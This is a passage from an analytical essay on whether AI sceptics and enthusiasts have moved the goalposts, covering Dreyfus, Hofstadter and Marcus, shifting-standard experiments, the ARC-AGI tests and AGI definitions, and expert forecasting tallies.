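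Dreyfus made a claim about chess that failed, so Martin and Williams are a little too kind to him when they conclude that he never said computers would not play good chess. The summary of his paper divides intelligent activities into four groups. It says significant progress in the two harder groups, one of which includes chess, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing model. Deep Blue, which made that progress in chess, was a digital computer. On television, Dreyfus defended only the part of his record that had held up.

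Even so, he had not moved any goalposts, because chess was never his main test. In 1965 he was already arguing that no digital computer would master riddles, the translation of ordinary language or the recognition of distorted patterns. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he complained that a reviewer had read him as offering a proof of impossibility, which he had explicitly denied doing.

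Machines running on digital chips have since reached those other goalposts, or come very close. Dreyfus died in 2017, before ChatGPT was released. He might have conceded, but he might also have claimed vindication, because neural networks broadly fit an idea of Claude Shannon's that he had quoted with approval. Shannon imagined a computer that works with patterns and "vague similarities", and in which no single component does an easily described job.

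### Hofstadter: a change of mind in public

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, made a stronger claim about chess than Dreyfus did. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that no chess program would be able to beat everyone, because a program that good would have general intelligence. It might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He labelled the prediction "Speculation".

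In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Hofstadter's claim about chess "thoroughly disproved". He was writing after Kasparov had won an earlier match against Deep Blue, but before Kasparov's defeat. Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, yet it couldn't have answered the question "What is checkmate?" Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because a reasoner who can step outside the game has creative powers that Deep Blue lacked. He added that this would remain true even if a later program beat Kasparov. Because he wrote this before Kasparov lost, he can't be accused of changing his mind afterwards, but no chess result could test his claim.

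Hofstadter's own reaction is often cited as an example of the AI effect. He told *The New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He had changed his standard, but he said so publicly, whereas people who move goalposts don't admit the change.

In 2023 Hofstadter went much further, saying in an interview that Amy Jo Kim published as *Doug Hofstadter* that some of his "most core beliefs about the world" were collapsing. He had expected anything remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years. The pace of progress, from Deep Blue and the Go programs to better translation and language models, had, he said, "completely caught me off guard". He found this terrifying and thought about it every day.

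In the 1960s he wrote a program that strung words together at random within the rules of grammar, and decided that its sentences meant nothing because the words did not track anything in the world. By 2023 he thought that the words of systems like ChatGPT mostly did, despite errors such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, so he felt obliged to say that there was meaning in them, and some degree of thought. He had kept his old standard and accepted that machines were starting to meet it, which is the opposite of what the charge alleges.

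Hofstadter's concession was partial and, at least for anyone who relied on what he published, late. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, which dates the interview to 29 June, he had been saying such things privately since at least 2014, while his public criticism of GPT-2 and GPT-3 circulated widely. The month after the interview, he wrote in *The Atlantic* about a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written his book. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him calling it "a travesty".

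### Marcus: the same concerns since 2012

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has written about neural networks since his doctorate in 1993, probably faces the charge more often than anyone else. In *The New Yorker* in 2012, he listed the shortcomings of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's models. He wrote that such systems could not represent causes, had no obvious way to make logical inferences, and were a long way from incorporating knowledge of what objects are for. They were also "likely to face challenges" with abstract ideas such as "sibling".

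Ten years later the writer Erik Hoel accused Marcus of shifting the goalposts. Marcus replied that Hoel had not pointed to a single goalpost that had moved, and that "my 2012 concerns still stand". Four days earlier, Marcus had published pictures in which the image generator DALL-E got wheels wrong, as evidence that it didn't understand what wheels are for. That concern was on his 2012 list, so Marcus was right in this exchange.

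The list is vague. "Likely to face challenges" sets no date or test, and "no obvious ways" describes the state of the art in 2012 without forecasting anything. The item on logic is the easiest to check. AI models have now proved famous theorems, with a computer verifying every step, so that concern no longer describes the best systems. Marcus could reply that he has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit symbols alongside them, which a model working with a proof checker has. That reply has some force, but it would let him attribute every success to the symbols and every failure to the network, unless he says beforehand what a network would have to do on its own.

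Marcus's examples also keep changing. In 2022 he cited incorrectly drawn wheels, and in 2024 he cited OpenAI's video generator Sora, whose objects did not reliably persist from one moment to the next. Developers repair such faults and he finds others, which hostile readers see as moving the goalposts. It isn't, because he never said that drawing wheels correctly would satisfy him. But it is fair to criticise him for not saying how many repairs would be enough.

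Marcus has only once backed something close to a barrier task, and he admitted defeat. The task was to solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. In his December 2024 post *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus wrote that machines had beaten these puzzles sooner than he had imagined, though the admission is in brackets near the end of a list of predictions that he thinks came true.

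The same list includes a 2022 warning that "scaling would not hold", meaning that bigger models and more data would stop bringing the gains they used to. More recently he has said that "pure scaling will not get us to AGI", and early in 2026 he joined the reply in *Nature* which denied that statistical approximation is general intelligence. These views are consistent, but the later ones are harder to prove wrong because AGI has no agreed definition and the leading companies no longer rely on scale alone.

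Narayanan and Kapoor, discussed in an earlier section, are a clearer case of living sceptics changing their standard. They first said their view would hold "even if AI improves itself", and later that it would hold "unless" AI does. But they changed that condition before any machine had met it, and they acknowledged part of the change.

### "The critics" as one person

In 1997 Dennett told sceptics that it was time to move the goalposts, and he named Dreyfus and Edgar Allan Poe as two of them. Dreyfus was present at the discussion. Poe, who died in 1849, had been sure that no machine could play chess.

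Speaking of "the critics" as a group can make different people's views look like one view that changed. Dreyfus had said since 1965 that chess was a formal game, and he thought this made it a poor test of everyday intelligence. Hofstadter thought that championship chess would take general intelligence, but later changed his mind and said so in a newspaper. Searle thought that even perfect play proves nothing about understanding. Someone who read Hofstadter in 1979 and heard Dreyfus in 1997 might think that the critics had quietly retreated from "chess takes a mind" to "chess is only a formal game".

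Critics as a group can also seem to raise their standards because those who are satisfied leave the argument. Suppose 100 critics have standards spread evenly from 1 to 100, none of them changes their standard, and each stops objecting once machines reach it. When machines are at level *c*, the average standard of the remaining critics is about (100 + *c*)/2. As machines improve from 20 to 60, that average rises from about 60 to about 80.

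Standards do vary this much. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of researchers, started from a list of 72 definitions of intelligence drawn from psychology, dictionaries and AI research. Sceptics also differ from one another. In late 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into those who think it is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and bad. Marcus collected protests from several people who felt that Newton had misclassified them or that his categories were wrong.

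These points don't excuse the poor record of scepticism as a whole. If 40 people each name something that machines will never do, and machines later do 38 of those things, the other two people have been consistent and may still be right. The record is a good reason to trust the next such prediction less, but not a reason to accuse those two of dishonesty.

### Experiments on shifting standards

Case histories cannot establish how common the habit is. Two sets of experiments come closer, though neither studied critics of AI.

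Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that are distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public divided the attributes in much the same way. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), about 800 people in the main experiment read an article about either the "artificial intelligence revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

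Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. Further studies tested other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, just mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected participants to play down logic, language and the other attributes shared with machines, but this did not happen. Participants only gave more weight to the attributes machines lack. The researchers call this "the AI effect", but it is only half of what McCorduck and Tesler described. The other half, playing down the attributes machines have, is the part that resembles moving the goalposts.

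The experiment has other limits as evidence for the charge. It measured views on what makes someone human, which is a different question from what makes something intelligent. It compared separate groups of people, so it did not show anyone abandoning a standard they had stated earlier. The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and people who now use such models every day may react more strongly or may no longer feel threatened.

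Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, followed the same people over time. Participants saw a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each, and said whether each was blue. The researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants as the series went on, and those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The researchers varied the procedure across seven studies, all with Harvard students.

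| Study | People | What the researchers changed | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Called more purplish dots blue |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a clear warning | The same |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with some told to be consistent and some also offered a cash prize | The same |
| 4 | 37 | The fall was sudden for some | The same |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Called fewer dots blue |
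| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Called more neutral faces threatening |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Rejected more borderline proposals |

Applied to AI, the main result suggests that as machines make fewer blunders, people will count smaller slips as blunders and so underrate the progress. Study 5 is an even closer parallel, because people grew stricter about what was blue when blue became common. Perhaps they also grow stricter about what counts as intelligence as clever machines become common. However, that study had only 22 participants.

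Warnings and instructions did not remove the effect, and the prize seems only to have weakened it. A critic may therefore change standards without noticing, in which case failing to acknowledge the change is not dishonest. This possibility is the most useful addition the experiments make to the case histories.

These studies give the charge only limited support. The shifts were in borderline cases, and a machine defeating a world champion isn't one. No participant had published a standard and then had to defend it. Research on searching for rare targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, usually finds the reverse, with people missing more of the targets as they become rarer. If human judgement does shift in this way, the effect would apply to enthusiasts as well as critics.

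### When enthusiasts change the standard

Critics who move the goalposts change their standard after machines have met it. Enthusiasts have less reason to do that, so the equivalent fault in their case would be to lower or drop a standard that machines have not met.

Simon's forecast is an early example. A computer did become the best chess player in the world, but in 1997, 40 years after his forecast instead of the ten he predicted. According to Dreyfus, Simon's group stopped talking about their chess program while it was losing. When Simon returned to the subject, he described a program for "highly creative" endgames, limited to positions in which one side gives check at every move. Dreyfus was an opponent and told the story with relish, but if his account is correct, the goal had narrowed from the whole game to one kind of endgame.

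Today the goal is AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to leaked documents, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed on another definition, a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports this agreement and the industry's growing dislike of the term.

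Profit is an odd measure of intelligence. Apple made over $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling phones. A system that could do nearly any job might earn very little if competitors sold one just as good, and the price of running a model of a given ability has been falling fast. The definition makes more sense as a contract term. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI, so Microsoft needed a high threshold that an accountant could check.

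In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. That August he called AGI "not a super useful term". The first statement was fairly firm, but OpenAI had not announced that it had built AGI, and Altman didn't say he had been overconfident. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing an AI enthusiast moving the goalposts. It isn't conclusive, because someone can believe AGI is within reach and also think the term is a poor one.

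The charge fits others less well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has "always disliked" the term "AGI", and in 2024 he was already writing about "powerful AI" instead. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, calls AGI "outdated". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has kept to the contract's definition and says nobody will meet it soon. His position is consistent, and it also suits Microsoft. Gizmodo concludes that the companies are backing away because language models cannot reach AGI. That is possible, but its evidence includes Apple's puzzle study, which is weaker than it first appeared. A simpler explanation is that a vague term causes problems once contracts depend on it.

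Enthusiasts can also lower the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether to call it general intelligence. The four scholars who declared in *Nature* this year that general intelligence has arrived used a standard that does not match many earlier definitions, though they defended it openly.

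*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that without a shared rule for deciding what counts as AGI, scientists, companies and regulators will each choose the threshold that suits their purposes. States have the same temptation. If two governments agreed to halt some kind of research once either reached AGI, the one ahead would find reasons to say that it hadn't got there yet, and the other would say that its rival had. Washington's chip rule avoids this particular dispute because it sets a threshold for processing performance.

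## When changing a standard is reasonable

A critic who drops a standard once a machine has met it may have learned that the standard was bad. People can't measure intelligence directly, so they use tasks like chess as stand-ins, and they may find out that a task was a poor stand-in when a machine first does it. Employers similarly treat a degree as a sign of diligence, but they would stop if people could buy degrees.

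### How a test can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A spelling test, for example, measures spelling well but wisdom very poorly. A test can be valid for people but not for machines. Someone who passes a law exam can usually follow a client's rambling story too, because people tend to acquire those abilities together, but a language model might have one without the other.

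Training on a test's content is the simplest way to spoil it, because a high score may then reflect memory. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked test data among the reasons why benchmarks predict real performance badly, along with overfitting, which means tuning a system to one test until it does better there than anywhere else.

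Familiarity with a test's format is a milder problem. People see the ARC puzzles, discussed below, as coloured grids, but language models receive them as grids of numbers. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models matched the numbers to the right colours although nobody had mentioned colours. They had therefore probably seen ARC material in training, though they had not necessarily memorised the answers.

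Critics can also pick a bad test because they misjudge what is hard for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception feels effortless because evolution has refined it for so long, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard even where it isn't. Narayanan objects that the paradox describes what AI researchers chose to work on and doesn't predict what will be difficult for machines. But research on the ARC puzzles gives the general point some support. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of that work, reports that how hard a task is for people does not correlate with how hard it is for AI.

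If so, someone who once thought that championship chess needed general intelligence made an honest mistake. But the same finding gives reason to doubt that the next task they name is a real barrier, because they probably chose it by the same faulty sense of difficulty.

### Neptune and the epicycles

Honest corrections and excuses can look alike, but the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed telling them apart by whether the change predicts anything new. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. In the usual telling, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe also rescued their theory by adding epicycles, small circles on top of larger ones, but these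 were added to match the movements they saw and predicted nothing new.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only accommodate facts that did not fit it. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* applies this distinction to critics of AI.

Suppose a machine passes a medical exam, and a critic answers that the questions were in its training data. This revised standard can be tested, because it implies that the machine will do much worse on a newly written exam. If it does just as well, the critic was wrong. A critic who says only that the machine "didn't really understand" the questions has made no prediction to test.

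A risky prediction can fail. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. It was reasonable to propose Vulcan, but not to keep believing in it after decades of fruitless searching.

Gary Marcus made a prediction of this kind in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model was a real advance but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and better results where a computer can check the answer. "Loads" is vague, but he would be wrong if a model did open-ended work reliably. In Epoch AI's November tests, no model met the standard for its staff, which fits his prediction so far.

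In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) doubts that ideas of intelligence form the core of a single research programme in Lakatos's sense, and compares them to lenses that each emphasise something different. That seems right about definitions, since no observation can refute them. Lakatos's distinction applies to the predictions a critic attaches to a definition, so it can't help with a critic who makes no predictions.

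### An illustration with numbers

A probability example with invented figures shows how far a critic may back away from a proposed test. The critic thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain system is generally intelligent, and a 30 per cent chance that the test is weak, meaning that a system can pass it without general intelligence. The two possibilities are independent, and either is enough for the system to pass.

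The system will fail only if it lacks general intelligence and the test is sound. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which leaves 0.335 for a pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is generally intelligent rises to 0.05/0.335, or about 15 per cent. The chance that the test is weak rises to 0.30/0.335, or about 90 per cent. (These add up to more than 100 per cent because both can be true.)

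So the critic is right to think much less of the test, but must still raise the estimate above 5 per cent. A failure would have cut it to zero, and if failing is evidence against a system, passing must be evidence in its favour.

The critic can return to 5 per cent only with separate evidence that the test is weak. If a program that plainly lacks general intelligence also passes, the test's weakness is enough to explain the first system's pass, and that pass is no longer evidence about the system's intelligence.

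Critics have usually named more than one barrier task. If *g* is the original belief in general intelligence, *w* is the chance that each test is weak, and the tests are independent, then the belief after the system passes *n* tests is *g*/(*g* + (1 − *g*)*w*ⁿ). Starting from 5 per cent, this belief grows as follows.

| Chance that each test is weak | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
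| 30% | 15% | 37% | 66% | 96% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% |

A critic who started with the 30 per cent figure and finds 66 per cent absurd after three passes has to say that the tests were more likely to be weak than the critic had thought. This is a respectable answer, but it means admitting that their judgement of barriers is unreliable, and others may then give less weight to the next barrier they name.

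The critic can also deny that the tests were independent. If three written exams share a single weakness, such as being answerable from the same training data, passing all three justifies no more than passing one does, about 15 per cent. Most sets of tests probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that AI will overcome the next barrier. For someone who began with no idea of the success rate, the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a critic named five barriers and AI has overcome all five, the chance that it overcomes the next one is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The rule does not estimate when that will happen, and overcoming a sixth barrier would still not prove that the machine was intelligent.

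The estimate also depends on counting every barrier, including those still standing. People forget these and remember the ones that fell, because a machine beating a champion makes a good story. If the same critic had named ten barriers and five were standing, the estimate would be 6/12, or one half. That may be too low, since some of the five may not have had time to fall.

### Chollet's definition and three versions of ARC

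The ARC tests are the best case to try these ideas on, because their designer published a definition of intelligence first and has kept building tests for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given what the learner already knew and how much it had practised. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data. If two people play chess equally well, but one has practised for ten years and the other for ten weeks, the second is the better learner.

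Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Summits and Goalposts* reports that in 2019 the best models scored around 5 per cent and people scored close to the maximum, and that OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 per cent in late 2024. The leading models now score 98.5 per cent, according to *Results*, the score table published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

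ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, kept the format but made it harder to succeed by trying huge numbers of simple operations until one fits the examples. Its puzzles might require the solver to combine several rules or read a shape as a symbol.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. At each step the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

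The scoring follows Chollet's definition fairly closely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score that compares the number of actions a player needs to finish each level on first exposure with a human baseline. A player can score up to 115 per cent on a level, but no more than 100 per cent overall. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those who completed it.

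### Two scores for the same model

The best model scored 0.51 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games at launch. The table shows later scores, alongside the scores on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, and the standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
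|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | | |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

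The two set-ups differ in what information the model retains. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted set-up uses the developer's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the earlier part of a long game.

In July OpenAI complained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and cut off its older history, so it struggled to learn over time. ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for everybody to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September ARC Prize began to publish both standard and adapted scores.

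OpenAI has the better argument about learning. The people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by wiping their memory after each move. The results also suggest memory was the bottleneck. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, the model's scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. The standard set-up is still the fairer way to compare companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions.

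Software can add more than memory, however. Zeng's team wrote a set-up called Schema, which has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent with Schema and 13.33 per cent without it. A critic could fairly credit some of the higher score to the researchers, because they gave the model a method for learning, and working out such a method is part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. This objection is much weaker against a set-up that only lets a model remember its own thoughts.

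The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent as a reason to distrust OpenAI's announcement. The adapted score of 99.9 per cent is more useful for judging state power, because armies and companies use models with their memory switched on.

### Whether the new versions moved the standard

Chollet and his colleagues have released a harder test each time machines did well on the old one, which is what people mean by moving the goalposts. But they never promised that a pass would settle whether a machine had general intelligence. When they launched ARC-AGI-3, they said a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

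The change from the first version to the second looks like a repair, since the definition and the format stayed the same and the new puzzles ruled out an easy way of solving them. Leakage is another reason to replace a test. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to the developer's computers. It requires developers not to keep them but admits that some may leak over time, which is partly why it releases a new version roughly once a year.

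ARC-AGI-3 was a bigger change. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls it the first major change of format since 2019, and it requires abilities that the earlier versions didn't, such as exploring and finding a goal. But it matches the 2019 definition better than they did, because its games also measure how much experience the player needed to succeed, while the grid puzzles checked only whether an answer was right.

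In making the change, the designers also risked being wrong. ARC Prize had predicted that even when a machine finished a game, it would need many more actions than a person. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize published this result and acknowledged that it had expected otherwise. *Summits and Goalposts* had called the ARC series progressive in Lakatos's sense while models were still scoring under 1 per cent. The designers' conduct since then supports that judgement, although their prediction failed.

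GPT-6 Astra's result still does not show that it learns more efficiently than people by Chollet's definition. The score counts only experience in the game itself, but the definition also accounts for what the player already knew, and a frontier model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Using a new game limits that advantage but does not remove it.

The results of this year's ARC Prize competitions, published on 4 December, cast more doubt on what the tests measure. Contestants have to submit programs that can run offline. Faisal reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24 per cent for last year's winner, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a much simpler program, with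 no neural network, that scores 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle.

Hardly anyone would call an entry built for a puzzle competition generally intelligent. Chen's score is therefore the kind of separate evidence that justifies a critic in going back to 5 per cent, at least for ARC-AGI-2. A frontier model's pass still means something, since the same model can also write software and draft contracts, but most of the case for its general intelligence then has to rest on those other abilities.

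Scores on a new version mislead in the other direction, because the designers aim for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Every new version therefore starts with low scores, however capable machines have become. The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* used that score as part of a case against AGI arriving very soon. The designers had chosen the puzzles because models failed them, so the 3 per cent was weaker evidence than it looked. Anyone who did count it as evidence against AGI arriving very soon should count a score of 95.8 per cent as evidence for it, though how much it counts depends on how weak they now think the test is.

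How long each version lasted may be more informative than its opening scores. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the adapted set-up counts. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that ARC was worth its side effects, because a famous test encourages companies to chase the top score. That may explain some of the acceleration, but the adapted scores were on games that the foundation doesn't publish, and models did well on them without instructions.

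ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, is the version most likely to move the standard. According to Faisal, it will test the ability to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition is broad enough to include invention and to justify new tests almost indefinitely. The human baseline will be a good check on whether the standard has moved. If ordinary members of the public can pass ARC-AGI-4, as they could its predecessors, the foundation will still be measuring the gap between machines and people in general. If only unusually inventive people can pass it, the standard will have risen from ordinary to exceptional human ability.

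War often requires learning quickly in unfamiliar conditions, with little chance to practise, as when an enemy changes its jamming technique. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning, so in this respect it is more relevant to state power than an exam. But its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and nothing in them tries to deceive the player. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the first model to score 100 per cent has extreme difficulty working out what its user wants, which would be a serious fault in a staff officer.

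### Verdicts that depend on the definition

Some verdicts on AI seem to change only because people are using different definitions. Nguyen's examples include two pioneers of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton believes that language models understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun has said that AI systems are not even as smart as a house cat, because they plan badly and don't understand the world. Nguyen thinks that Hinton is judging behaviour while LeCun is judging reasoning, and that their dispute would be easier to sort out if each kind of intelligence had its own word.

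*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests how much the choice of definition matters. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judges it by several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on performance, not under those based on psychological testing, a ladder of capability levels or Chollet's idea of learning efficiency. Economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

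The verdict on learning efficiency relied partly on the previous year's best competition score on ARC-AGI-2, 24 per cent, which Chen's entry has since far exceeded. If someone kept Chollet's definition and now gave a more favourable verdict, they would be responding to new evidence, as anyone applying a standard should. Switching to another definition because it gives the answer one prefers is not reasonable, and enthusiasts can do that as easily as critics.

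OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra came close to such a switch. The company's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent score, which measures how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar games. EconoTimes points out that this leaves open whether the model meets OpenAI's definition, and that the company reported no result for the model on GDPval, a benchmark of economic work.

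## How forecasts by sceptics and enthusiasts have turned out

A forecast with a number and a date is much harder to redefine afterwards than a claim about intelligence, so it is a better test of whether AI has fallen short of expectations, as people who call it hype believe, or exceeded them. Two recent tallies seem to contradict each other. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October and concluded that nearly everybody had expected too little. In December a Chinese count of dated AI promises going back to 1958 found that about 10 per cent had been kept on time.

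### The LEAP panel

Many of the forecasts Todd used come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do about 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. Every question states in advance what will count as the answer.

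The institute ties panellists' pay to their accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. The best-known is the Brier score. Someone who gives an event the probability *q* gets a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* therefore expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Someone who believes 70 per cent and says so expects a penalty of 0.21, but would expect 0.27 after saying 95 per cent to sound bold. The rule does little to encourage honesty on questions about 2040, because nobody can score those for years.

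LEAP's main weakness is low participation. Of the 719 computer scientists on the organisers' full list, 61 completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the panel resembles the list on observable characteristics, and report that this leaves the main results unchanged, but weighting can't correct for differences in opinion that the list doesn't record. The project does have ties to both sceptics and enthusiasts, since Arvind Narayanan is a co-author and Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra worked, helped to fund it.

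*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) points out that the institute misdescribed one of its LEAP results. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer.

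### Todd's figures, checked

The table lists Todd's forecasts alongside other people's. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. A time horizon, explained below, measures the length of tasks that AI can manage.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Other forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
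| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 | Experts: 14% in 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic | $225bn by end of 2026, for all frontier companies | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
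| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 12% by 2027 | Most people: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |

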